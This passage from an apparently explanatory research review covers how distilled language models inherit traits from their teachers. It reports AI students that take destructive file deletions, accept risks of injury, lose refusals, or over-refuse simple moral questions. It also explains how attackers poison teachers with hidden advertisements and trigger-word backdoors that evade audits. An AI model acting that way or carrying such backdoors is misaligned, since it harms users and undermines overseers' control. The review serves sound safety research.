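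The students cannot have copied this decline from R1. Yao and colleagues suggest that they learned the form of long reasoning without learning to use it to recall facts. But most of the models they tested that had learned to reason only by trial and error (reinforcement learning), without a teacher or worked examples, also lost accuracy. Training that concentrates on mathematics and code may therefore be enough to cause the loss. The measure also gives a model that says it does not know an answer no better score than one that invents an answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found a similar decline on three tests of hallucination, both in models trained by reinforcement learning and in models trained on R1's reasoning.

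Reasoning habits, by contrast, seem to pass from teacher to student. According to *ReJump* (2025), distilled models explore and check more than their base models, but they also overthink more and forget earlier steps more often. These habits may help on puzzles that reward exploration and hurt on ordinary mathematics problems.

A distilled model can give more correct answers while making more factual errors in its reasoning. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on a DeepSeek model's solutions to medical exam questions. The student's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.1%, measured by the most common answer among 64 sampled solutions per question. Another language model then checked individual steps of the student's reasoning without seeing the rest of the solution.

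| Model | Reasoning steps with a factual error |
|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 30.6% |
| Student of a weaker teacher | 41.1% |
| Student of the DeepSeek teacher | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek teacher | 17.3% |

In one case the student gave the correct answer but confused a kidney's inability to dilute urine with an inability to concentrate it. Two clinicians labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them, and each found an increase of about 13 points. Other AI judges all found an increase too, but disagreed about its size. The increase also remained when Jiang and colleagues looked only at questions that the student answered correctly both before and after distillation.

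The two students had different teachers, and the difference in their errors counts as inheritance under the formula used so far, which does not require the teacher to have the same flaw. The DeepSeek teacher made far fewer errors than its student, so the student can hardly have copied most of them. Jiang and colleagues think the student learned to write like an expert without the knowledge to get each claim right. Their results with other students fit this explanation. Errors increased less in students with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and they decreased in a much weaker Mistral model that had made more errors to begin with.

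Part of the increase came from how the researchers produced the training data. When the teacher could not solve a question, they showed it the correct option and asked it to reason towards that answer. Only 4.3% of the solutions were produced this way, but removing them eliminated about a quarter of the increase.

### Stereotypes, refusals and privacy in R1's students

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared four of R1's students with instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests and refuse harmful ones. On average, the R1 students gave stereotyped responses to 10.50% of neutral prompts, compared with 4.91% for the instruction-tuned models. The R1 students also declined to judge 32% of simple moral questions, compared with 0.52% for the instruction-tuned models. Their average toxicity was 20.28%, close to the instruction-tuned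 models' 17.72%.

The students leaked less private information than the instruction-tuned models. The researchers put people's contact details and other private information in the prompt, then asked the model to reveal some of it. When the prompt also included three examples of refusing such requests, the leak rate was 5% for the students and 22% for the instruction-tuned models. When the examples showed disclosure instead, the rates were 50% and 97%.

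The results for individual models are less uniform than the averages. Each cell below gives the instruction-tuned model's figure, then the student's.

| Student | Stereotyped responses | Toxicity | Moral questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 16% → 39% | 12% → 23% | 0% → 50% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 2% → 2% | 33% → 16% | 0% → 16% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 0% → 0% | 27% → 22% | 2% → 21% |
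| Llama, 8 billion | 0% → 1% | 8% → 20% | 1% → 41% |

The rise in stereotyping comes almost entirely from the smallest student, so it is poor evidence that R1 passes on stereotypes in general. Refusals, by contrast, increased in all four students. The toxicity figures are close on average only because two students became more toxic and two became less toxic. The instruction-tuned models ranged from 8% to 33%, while the students all fell between 16% and 23%. This convergence could come from their common teacher or from any other training they shared.

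Kini and colleagues cannot separate the teacher's bias from the effect of further training, because they tested neither R1 nor students of another teacher. In addition, their baselines were instruction-tuned models rather than the models from which DeepSeek made the students. Yao and colleagues list the plain Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B as the starting points of two of the students, and *AALC* (2025) names Qwen2.5-Math as that of the 7-billion-parameter one. The instruction-tuned versions had extra training that these students never received, so a student might differ from its baseline because of what it learned from R1 or because it missed that training.

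The audit's one rough control is another 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned on a different set of reasoning examples. It gave stereotyped responses to 16% of neutral prompts, the same as the instruction-tuned model, so learning from written reasoning does not seem to raise the rate by itself. However, this does not show that R1 was the cause of its student's higher rate, because the two fine-tuned models learned from different data and probably started from different weights.

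### Unfinished solutions in on-policy distillation

Developers can discard a teacher's bad answers before training in sequence distillation, but not in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the training text. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Do As I Do, Not As I Say*, compared the two methods on models that process images and text, using a Qwen3-VL teacher with 8 billion parameters and a student with 2 billion.

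The teacher was reliable on chart questions, finishing 99% of its solutions within the length limit. On these questions, on-policy distillation with 300 training questions reached 82.6% accuracy, nearly as good as sequence distillation with 3,000. On geometry problems, the teacher finished only 78% of its solutions. After training on 900 of these problems, the on-policy student had 40.2% accuracy and finished 63% of its solutions. The sequence student, trained only on the teacher's correct answers, had 48.1% accuracy and finished 76%. Unfinished solutions accounted for 6.6 points of the 7.9-point accuracy gap between the two students.

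The untrained student finished only 65%, so this result alone might mean that on-policy distillation failed to fix an existing weakness. Yang and colleagues therefore took the sequence student, which finished 76%, and continued training it on-policy. Its completion rate fell to 62%, so on-policy training had undone the earlier improvement.

The teacher's probabilities may explain this. Where a finished solution ends, the teacher gave the end-of-response token a probability of about 98%. In solutions the student never finished, that probability stayed below 0.1% at every position. A student that matches the teacher on such text learns to keep writing. Restricting the loss to solutions the student had finished did not help, and neither did four other changes to the method.

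It is unclear whether the teacher causes the failure. The student most often failed to finish the problems that the teacher also left unfinished, but those may just be the hardest ones. The researchers had no second teacher that reliably finished geometry problems, but they did vary the teacher's text in sequence distillation. Training on unfiltered solutions lowered the completion rate from 76% to 69%. Training only on solutions that reached an answer, right or wrong, brought it back to 74%. For this flaw, removing unfinished solutions seems to matter more than removing wrong ones.

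### Why the results differ, and whether repair is possible

The results are mixed partly because some teacher errors are systematic and others are random. A teacher's confident errors on a rare class are systematic, but its errors on badly matched sentences may be random enough to average out, which would explain why the translation students did better than their teachers on those sentences. Filtering can also prevent a student from inheriting a flaw. Students can develop new flaws when the training text requires knowledge they lack, as in the medical experiment.

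Students can also lose good behaviour that rarely appears in their training text. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* that examples of truthfulness or ethical judgement may be scarce in the training data, and that a small student uses its limited capacity for more common patterns. This would fit R1's students, since about three-quarters of their training samples were reasoning problems.

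Shubham and colleagues also propose a repair that needs neither the teacher nor the original training data. It adjusts the student to favour good answers over bad ones in a small set of examples, while penalising changes to its weights and to its predictions on unrelated text. The repair improved a score based on the probabilities of good and bad answers in students distilled from GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. The score improved by 5% to 9% for ethics and 2% to 5% for truthfulness, while the students' ability to predict text worsened by at most 1.6%. The gains are modest, and a better score does not necessarily mean that a student writes fewer false statements.

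## Experiments with planted traits in data that never mention them

Researchers can plant a trait in one teacher and not in another, which gives them a control that most experiments on ordinary distillation lack. They can also remove every mention of the trait from the training data so that the student cannot simply copy it.

### Owls and misalignment in lists of numbers

The owl experiment by Cloud and colleagues has five steps:

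1. Take a model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, and give it a system prompt saying that it loves owls. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher write sequences of numbers.
3. Discard every response that contains anything other than numbers in a strict format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, without the system prompt, on the remaining sequences. This is the student.
5. Ask the student many questions such as "What's your favorite animal?" and count how often it names the owl.

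The two baselines were the original model and a student trained on numbers that the original model wrote without the system prompt. The second baseline rules out the possibility that simply training on numbers makes a model prefer owls. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students of the owl-loving teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline.

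Cloud and colleagues obtained the same effect with a teacher they had made broadly misaligned, meaning it gave harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions. The student became misaligned even though they had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's output. Students also became misaligned when they were trained on the teacher's written reasoning about mathematics problems, even though the researchers kept only solutions that were correct and looked harmless. Students of aligned control teachers did not become misaligned.

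A student may name an animal more often without having learned to like it. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* by training students on number lists from teachers that loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, students named a cat in 42% of answers if their teacher loved cats and 39% if it hated them, compared with 8% for the original model. These students seem to have picked up the topic of cats more than the teacher's attitude to them. The attitude mattered more for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers if their teacher loved it and 3% if it hated it.

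The effect also occurs in models that handle both images and text. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, trained one teacher to choose pictures of a particular animal, and a control teacher to choose that animal only half the time from the same pairs of pictures. Both teachers then counted geometric shapes in new images and wrote numbers from a range that depended on the count. The researchers kept an image only if both teachers had answered correctly, so the two students' training data differed only in the numbers. The student of the biased teacher chose the animal up to about 10 percentage points more often than the control student.

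### Faithful paraphrases

Developers rarely distill lists of numbers, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary prose. They had teachers paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates. The teachers and students were all GPT-4.1 nano, and the control teacher had no system prompt. Another model scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 for faithfulness. The researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less and any that contained words related to the animal. Each student trained on 10,000 paraphrases.

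Students of a dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than control students, and students of an eagle-loving teacher chose eagles 11.1 points more often. The gains for elephants and wolves were only 2 to 3 points, and the gain for owls was not statistically significant. A trait that transfers well through numbers may therefore transfer poorly through prose.

In a second test, the teachers had to paraphrase sentences that insulted their favourite animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious. The gain was similar, at 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. Students of the control teacher, which had paraphrased the same insults, showed no significant change, so reading about dolphins does not explain the result. The dolphin-loving teacher softened or reversed the insult in only 0.3% of its paraphrases, so its data contained many unfavourable remarks about dolphins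 and almost no favourable ones.

### The transfer ratio

None of these figures shows how much of the teacher's trait reaches the student. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measure this by dividing the change in the student by the change in the teacher:

transfer ratio = (student of altered teacher − student of unaltered teacher) / (altered teacher − unaltered teacher)

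A ratio of 0 means that nothing transferred, and a ratio of 1 means that the student changed as much as the teacher did.

König and colleagues planted a willingness to answer harmful requests. They found a direction in the teacher's activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and subtracted it with increasing strength to suppress refusals. They then trained a student with the same base model on the teacher's answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts. The table shows what percentage of 100 harmful requests each model answered unsafely.

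| Steering strength | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | Ratio | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered) | 4 | 6 | – | 1 | 2 | – |
| 0.10 | 23 | 12 | 0.32 | 14 | 1 | −0.08 |
| 0.15 | 59 | 25 | 0.35 | 45 | 5 | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 83 | 41 | 0.44 | 94 | 25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 92 | 60 | 0.61 | 97 | 33 | 0.32 |

The Qwen ratio rises steadily, reaching (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 54 / 88 = 0.61 at the highest strength. The Llama ratio stays near zero until the teacher answers almost every harmful request.

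The ratio is unreliable when the teacher has barely changed. At a strength of 0.05, the Qwen teacher answered 5 harmful requests instead of 4 and its student 7 instead of 6, so one extra answer each gave a perfect ratio of 1.00. König and colleagues also trained only one student per setting. They did not test whether subtracting a random direction would have a similar effect, so some of the students' unsafe behaviour might come from training on the output of any disrupted teacher. At the highest strength, 19% of the Llama teacher's test responses were degenerate text.

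### Transfer between different base models

In all these experiments the teacher and student had the same base model. Cloud and colleagues found that numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher did not affect a student built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The trait did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. If traits could pass only between models with a shared origin, a company that distilled a competitor's model into its own would face little risk from subliminal learning.

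The limit is not strict, because Tang and colleagues found weak transfer between separately trained models. They trained thousands of students under varied settings and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than every control student. This happened for 97% of students that had the same base model as their teacher, and for 19% when the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed. The 19% amounts to 5,010 students, and chance would produce more than 586 only 5% of the time. However, many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so practical distillation may transfer less.

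A failed transfer between two models is also weak evidence about other pairs. Tang and colleagues compared versions of the same model saved at different points in pretraining and found that some were good teachers but poor students. In one on-policy experiment, an early version could pass on a preference to later versions but acquired almost nothing from them. Swapping the teacher and student roles of two finished models could also change the strength of transfer considerably.

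With on-policy distillation, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In 13 of them, the preference transferred more strongly than it did from a teacher built on the student's own base model. But in this form of distillation the student learns from the teacher's probability for "bear" at every position, so the training signal is related to the trait even if the text never mentions bears. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues excluded the names of ten animals from the loss, and transfer from a small Pythia model to a larger one almost disappeared.

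### Imprinting through correct answers

Tang and Yen's experiment with harm-avoiding and harm-accepting copies of Qwen3-32B is better evidence that a trait can pass between models from different companies, because most of its students learned only from the teacher's text. They call the effect imprinting.

The two teachers trained on 22 scenarios, including one in which a planned change carries a 2% chance of injury. The harm-avoiding teacher learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting teacher learned to treat 2% as low enough to proceed. During training, the researchers pushed each teacher's activations towards the opposite choice, so that it had to learn the intended one strongly enough to overcome the push.

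Tang and Yen also trained a control teacher on 22 neutral choices, such as whether to give a distance in metres or feet. They did this because, in a pilot that used statements about personality, training on unrelated statements in the same format had produced 68% of the apparent shift towards accepting harm when the model answered without reasoning. With the new scenarios, the control teacher did not differ significantly from the unmodified model, which avoided harm in 50.6% of the test scenarios. The harm-avoiding copy did so in 56.3% and the harm-accepting copy in 24.9%.

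The students trained on the teachers' correct answers to questions from a pool of 16,364 science and reasoning problems. None of these answers contained a harmful request or a refusal. In one test scenario, a delivery company can halve its delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Two students built on IBM's Granite model listed much the same benefits and risks. The student of the harm-accepting teacher chose the faster routes, noting that others in the industry already accepted such risks. The student of the harm-avoiding teacher kept the safer routes.

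The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each student avoided harm. The last column gives the difference between the students of the two altered teachers, in percentage points. The bottom three rows come from a repeat of the experiment with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B.

| Teacher | Student | Before distillation | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap |
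|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
| Qwen | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 | 15.2 |
| Qwen | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| Mistral | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 30.8 | 26.6 | 44.3 | 13.6 |
| Mistral | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 16.4 | 6.0 |
| Mistral | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 30.7 | 0.3 |

The Ministral and Granite students avoided harm slightly more often after learning from the harm-accepting Qwen teacher than before, but control students given the same training with an unmodified teacher improved much more. Comparing the two students only with their own base models would therefore have given the misleading impression that the harm-accepting teacher had made them safer.

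The gaps of 27.7 and 23.5 points come from single training runs. When Tang and Yen trained these students twice more with different random seeds, the gaps were 18.7 and 23.2 points for the Qwen student and 18.6 and 16.7 for the Granite student. The three-run averages are about 23 and 20 points. The two Qwen teachers differed by 31.4 points, so the Qwen student picked up roughly three-quarters of that difference and the Granite student roughly three-fifths. These proportions are as large as the highest ratio that König and colleagues found with a shared base model.

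The students of the harm-avoiding teacher also became more cautious when no one was at risk. In scenarios where only property could be damaged, the Qwen student of the harm-avoiding teacher took the practical option 85% of the time, compared with 95% for the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher. The trait they acquired may therefore be a general reluctance to accept any kind of loss, including harm to people.

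Tang and Yen found no consistent effect on two benchmarks that measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, but the altered teachers themselves hardly differed on these benchmarks. On one, the harm-accepting Qwen teacher complied with 30.7% of requests and the harm-avoiding one with 31.4%. Because students had so little difference to inherit, the result does not show that refusals fail to transfer.

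It is unclear why the Mistral teachers had less effect. They differed from each other by 26.8 points, almost as much as the Qwen teachers did. Belonging to the same model family does not explain the pattern either, since the Qwen student moved further than the Ministral student when the teachers were Mistral models.

### Agents that delete files

Developers also distill agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama model to delete things, using 150 tasks in which deletion was the right action. This teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as producing a report. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove", "wipe" or "clean". They then trained a fresh copy of the same Llama model on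 the remaining plans.

The student faced ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or choose a reversible action like archiving. In one version, the student only stated a plan. In another, it could investigate first, and its actions took effect in a simulated system. One control teacher had trained on random harmless tasks, and another on the original 150 tasks with every deletion replaced by a reversible action.

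| Model | Destructive action first, plan only | Destructive action first, simulated system | Simulated episodes that ended in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of deletion-prone teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Part of the increase in the plan-only test comes from the teachers' habit of writing short plans that go straight to one action, rather than from a tendency to delete. A student that learns this habit will sometimes go straight to a destructive action, which would explain the 16.4% for the student of the random-task teacher. When students could investigate first, both controls stayed close to the original model in their first actions, but the student of the deletion-prone teacher did not. That student still obeyed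 explicit prohibitions, taking destructive actions in 3% or fewer of the protected tasks in nearly every test.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. The three runs behind the 35.5% average gave 59.8%, 37.8% and 8.8%. When the researchers removed a single plan from the lowest run's training data and retrained, its rate rose from 8.8% to 27.8%.

The filter may have contributed some of the signal. It removed between 39% and 84% of the deletion-prone teacher's plans, but almost none of the control teachers'. The surviving plans covered only some of the original tasks, and which tasks remained depended on the teacher's bias, so the set could reflect that bias even if every plan in it looked harmless. This cannot be the full explanation, because transfer also occurred in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the filter kept most of the data.

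Dang and colleagues also distilled the Llama teacher into a Qwen student, which chose a destructive action first in 25.5% of plans, up from 16.2% before distillation. This is weak evidence of transfer between model families, because the 9.3-point increase is smaller than the 15.2-point increase that the random-task teacher produced in a Llama student, and there was no Qwen control student.

### Attempts at a remedy

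Inspecting the data has mostly failed to reveal the hidden traits. Cloud and colleagues asked language models to detect the traits in their datasets and examined many examples by hand, but neither method worked reliably. Dang and colleagues had a language model check 1,200 filtered plans for any hint of deletion. It removed one plan, and the students' average rate of destructive plans did not fall.

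A more precise method is to locate the tokens on which the teachers' predictions differ. Tang and Yen fed each answer to both altered teachers and marked every token that the teacher that wrote the answer predicted correctly and the other did not. These "divergence tokens" made up about 2% of the text and were mostly ordinary words, punctuation and formatting. For instance, the word "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and never in the harm-avoiding teacher's.

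Tang and Yen then trained new students with these positions masked out of the loss. The gap between the two Granite students fell by 59%, from 23.5 to 9.5 points, and the gap between the Qwen students fell by 29%, from 27.7 to 19.6. Masking the same number of random positions did not reduce the Granite gap and barely changed the Qwen gap. The Granite result is more convincing, because the reduced Qwen gap is still larger than the 18.7 points that one of the repeat runs gave without masking, so chance could account for some of the fall. Masking also requires a comparison teacher that differs in the unwanted trait, which a developer who distills a commercial model usually won't have.

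Rewriting the answers did not remove the trait. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained student models paraphrase the Qwen teachers' answers before training. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often. One reason may be that much of the signal remained after paraphrasing. After Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the answers, about 63% to 66% of the words from divergence positions were divergence tokens again, compared with 6% to 12% of words chosen at random.

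The model that rewrites the teacher's answers can also influence the student. The Qwen student's harm avoidance ended up 14.5 points below its level before distillation when Ministral rewrote the unmodified teacher's answers, and 18.6 points above it when Granite did.

Tang and Yen next tried to correct students after distillation. They compared fine-tuning on 5,000 answers from a safety dataset with preference training, which uses pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. The table shows harm avoidance for students of the unmodified Qwen teacher and of the harm-accepting one.

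| Later training | Qwen student, unmodified teacher | Qwen student, harm-accepting teacher | Granite student, unmodified teacher | Granite student, harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 31.0% | 44.7% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning on safety answers | 3.1% | 3.5% | 7.6% | 4.1% |
| General safety preferences | 52.1% | 39.3% | 72.5% | 65.5% |
| Preferences resembling the test | 54.0% | 38.9% | 62.6% | 55.0% |

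Both kinds of preference training made the students avoid harm more, but students of different teachers still differed. For Granite, general preference training reduced the difference from 16.6 to 7.0 points, and the student of the harm-accepting teacher ended up far more cautious than the other student had been at the start. For Qwen, the difference hardly changed. Fine-tuning on safety answers nearly eliminated the difference, but only because all four students then accepted almost every risk.

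Changing the distillation itself may work better. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty that keeps the student close to its base model early in training:

loss = −log p(y | c) + λ × (difference between the base model's probabilities and the student's)

The weight λ is 1 during the first of three passes over the data, then falls gradually to zero. Across five models trained on number lists, the penalty cut the average rise in the probability of the teacher's favourite animal from 3.0 to 0.2 percentage points. With written solutions to mathematics problems, it cut the rise from 3.3 to 0.9 points and reduced the gain in mathematics accuracy only from 23.0 to 22.2 points. One Llama model lost more of its accuracy gain, 7.3 points. Applying the penalty late in training worked less well than applying it early. Paraphrasing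 the prompts and freezing some of the student's layers were less reliable.

Unlike this penalty, many other methods require the developer to know which trait to prevent. One, from Liu, Dong and Fan's *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), limits how far the student can move along a direction associated with a particular trait. It reduced the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%. Another, inoculation prompting, adds the system prompt that produces the trait to the training examples, so a developer can use it only if they already know the trait, as *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out.

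### From constructed teachers to commercial ones

Experiments with teachers that were given a trait on purpose show that a student can acquire a trait its training text never mentions, but they cannot show how often this happens in commercial distillation. The researchers chose traits they could plant and measure, and usually trained each student only on one teacher's output. A commercial developer may combine several teachers with other data and train the student further afterwards. Diluting a teacher's output probably weakens the transfer, since Tang and Yen found that replacing some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the unmodified teacher's made students more harm-avoiding.

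A commercial teacher's trait may be weaker than a planted one, but a student can change more than its teacher did. The harm-avoiding Qwen teacher avoided harm only 5.7 points more often than the unmodified model, yet its students did so 7 to 13 points more often than the unmodified model's students. Tang and colleagues also found that teachers with similar preferences for bears could pass on very different amounts of that preference. Teachers trained on documents that stated the preference at the end passed on much more than those trained on documents that stated it at the start. Testing a teacher's behaviour may therefore not show how strongly it will affect a student.

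Tang and Yen's results also compare two ordinary released models as teachers. The unmodified Qwen teacher avoided harm in 50.6% of scenarios and the unmodified Mistral teacher in 36.8%. All three student models avoided harm more often after learning from Qwen than from Mistral, by 19 points for the Qwen student and 14 points for each of the others. These differences suggest that commercial teachers can pass on dispositions that nobody planted for an experiment. The evidence is limited, because each figure comes from one training run and the two sets of answers probably did not cover exactly the same questions. The teachers also differ in many other ways, including how they write and reason, and those differences may have caused the gap between the students instead.

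## Experiments with poisoned teachers and triggered behaviour

A teacher's flaws can also be planted by an attacker. In data poisoning, the attacker adds examples of an unwanted behaviour to a model's training data. A backdoor is a behaviour tied to a trigger, such as an unusual word in the prompt, and the model seems normal until the trigger appears. An attacker who poisons only the teacher may still affect its students. Experiments with backdoors are also relevant to the more common question of whether a student keeps its teacher's refusals, because refusals, like backdoors, appear only on certain prompts.

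### Planted advertisements

Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, made a teacher advertise a fictitious brand called Gibble. They assumed an attacker who can add only a few examples to the teacher's fine-tuning data, such as a contractor hired to write them. They fine-tuned the teacher, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google, on 10,000 examples from 20 tasks. They then trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma student on the teacher's written answers to 5,000 prompts from ten other tasks.

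In the untargeted version of the attack, 50 of the teacher's examples (0.5%) contained an advertisement, and these examples covered the kinds of task that the student would later learn. In the targeted version, 25 examples (0.25%) contained an advertisement, all for the task of summarising product reviews. The table shows the percentage of answers with an advertisement, averaged over three runs.

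| Attack | Test tasks | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Tasks the student trained on | 69.2 | 73.6 |
| Untargeted | Tasks neither model trained on | 5.6 | 33.4 |
| Targeted | Review summaries | 69.4 | 76.9 |
| Targeted | Other tasks | 0 | 0 |

An unpoisoned teacher and its student never mentioned Gibble, so all mentions by the poisoned teacher's student count as inherited. The differences of 4 and 8 points between teacher and student are small compared with the variation between runs. But the student also exceeded its teacher with every other planted bias that Chaudhari and colleagues tried. For example, a teacher trained to suggest meat dishes in recipe summaries did so 46.8% of the time, and its student did so 72.4% of the time. That student was a Qwen model and its teacher a Gemma model, so the effect does not require shared starting weights. Logit distillation raised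 or lowered the rates by only about 4 points.

Chaudhari and colleagues do not fully explain why students become more biased than their teachers, but the training data suggests a reason. In the untargeted attack, almost all of the teacher's examples were free of advertisements, which taught it to leave them out of most tasks. The teacher then put advertisements in about 69% of the answers it wrote for the student. These answers covered all ten of the student's tasks, so the student had no clean task from which to learn to leave advertisements out. The targeted attack fits this explanation. Nine of the student's ten tasks were clean, and the student put advertisements only in product reviews, leaving them out of even summaries of film reviews.

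The way the models choose tokens may also contribute. A student that has learned to advertise 69% of the time may do so more often if it always chooses the most probable token, as the models did in the main tests. In one comparison, the student's rate was 10 percentage points above the teacher's when both models chose tokens this way, and 5 to 8 points above it when both drew tokens at random.

General-purpose checks did not catch the poisoning. Another language model, asked to score the teacher's training examples for bias, rated the poisoned ones much like clean ones, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on a standard knowledge test. The poisoning would be easier to spot in the distillation data, where a developer who read a few dozen of the teacher's answers would probably notice the brand name.

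### Benchmark scores and triggered refusals

The advertisements were in the text the student trained on. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested two traits that the training text did not show. They trained some teachers on multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA and ARC-Challenge benchmarks. They trained others to refuse any request that contained a trigger, which was a made-up word, a five-digit number or a set of three common words.

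The students were Qwen and Gemma models, some the same size as their teacher and some smaller. They trained on 3,000 number lists or on 3,000 answers to general questions. For each dataset, one student learned from the text alone and another from the teacher's probabilities for the same text. The table shows percentages averaged over four students.

| Distillation | GPQA accuracy | ARC-Challenge accuracy | Refusals, all triggers | Refusals, common-word trigger |
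|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 72.7 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Number lists, text | 29.4 | 75.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Number lists, probabilities | 28.2 | 74.7 | 9.9 | 5.0 |
| General answers, text | 31.1 | 75.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| General answers, probabilities | 31.1 | 75.2 | 31.0 | 57.5 |

The GPQA gains are weak evidence because the test has only 198 questions and guessing would give 25%. Mansurov and colleagues ran a control in which the smallest Qwen student learned from a teacher not trained on the benchmark. The student of the benchmark-trained teacher got three more questions right than the control student when both trained on number lists, and ten more when both trained on general answers.

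The ARC-Challenge result is stronger for this student. It scored 56.3% after training on number lists from the benchmark-trained teacher, and 47.4% after training on lists from the control teacher. The benchmark-trained teacher had not seen the test questions, so the student cannot have inherited memorised answers to them. The student may have become better at science questions, or just at the multiple-choice format. The Gemma students hardly changed on this benchmark, and most of the figures come from a single training run.

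The refusals followed a different pattern. The teachers refused 98.5% to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger, but students trained on text refused no more often than they had before distillation. Students trained on probabilities often refused, in one case 85.5% of the time. They rarely used the teacher's wording, and some invented a reason. One declined to list the best countries to visit, saying that the trigger, 19152, was a mistyped year. A search for the teacher's exact sentence found no refusals in any student, so an auditor who relied on it would have missed the backdoor.

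A teacher's probabilities can pass on a behaviour that does not appear in its text, as an invented example shows. Suppose 500 of the 3,000 prompts contain one word of a three-word trigger, and this word alone raises the teacher's probability of refusing to 0.1%. The expected number of refusals in those 500 answers is 0.5, and about 60% of such datasets would contain none. A student trained on the text then has no refusals to learn from, but a student trained on the probabilities is pushed slightly towards refusing on all 500 prompts and can learn to associate refusal with the word.

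However, students trained on a teacher's probabilities do not always inherit its backdoor. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) used logit distillation on six teachers with standard backdoors, whose triggers almost never occur in ordinary prompts. These triggers worked on the students less than 6% of the time. Triggers made of words that are common separately but rare together worked up to about 60% of the time, and transfer grew as more of the distillation prompts contained one of the words. Rare triggers worked more often in Mansurov and colleagues' experiment, where the made-up word produced refusals in 11% to 42% of cases after logit distillation on general answers. It is unclear why the two studies differ.

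### When a narrow behaviour passes to the student

These results suggest that a behaviour seen only on certain prompts passes to the student if the distillation prompts elicit it, or if the student sees the teacher's full probabilities on prompts that come close to eliciting it. The Gibble advertisements met the first condition, while the triggered refusals met only the second. Broad traits depend less on the choice of prompts, since a general attitude to risk can affect answers to almost any prompt, as in Tang and Yen's imprinting experiment. R1's students trained on text rather than probabilities, which suggests that political refusals would pass to them mainly if some of DeepSeek's prompts touched on censored subjects.

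In earlier work, König and colleagues weakened students' refusals using only text answers to harmless prompts, which seems to break the rule. But a behaviour that looks narrow can come from a broad change in the teacher. Their change affected the teacher's response to every prompt, so its harmless answers may have carried traces of the change to a student with the same base model.

A teacher's behaviour does not always pass to the student, even when the training prompts elicit it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, trained students on the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. On a separate test, o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of prompts. After distillation, the unsafe rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for a Gemma student and from 5.7% to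 8.3% for a Qwen student. The rise for a Llama student, from 12.5% to 13.9%, was not statistically significant.

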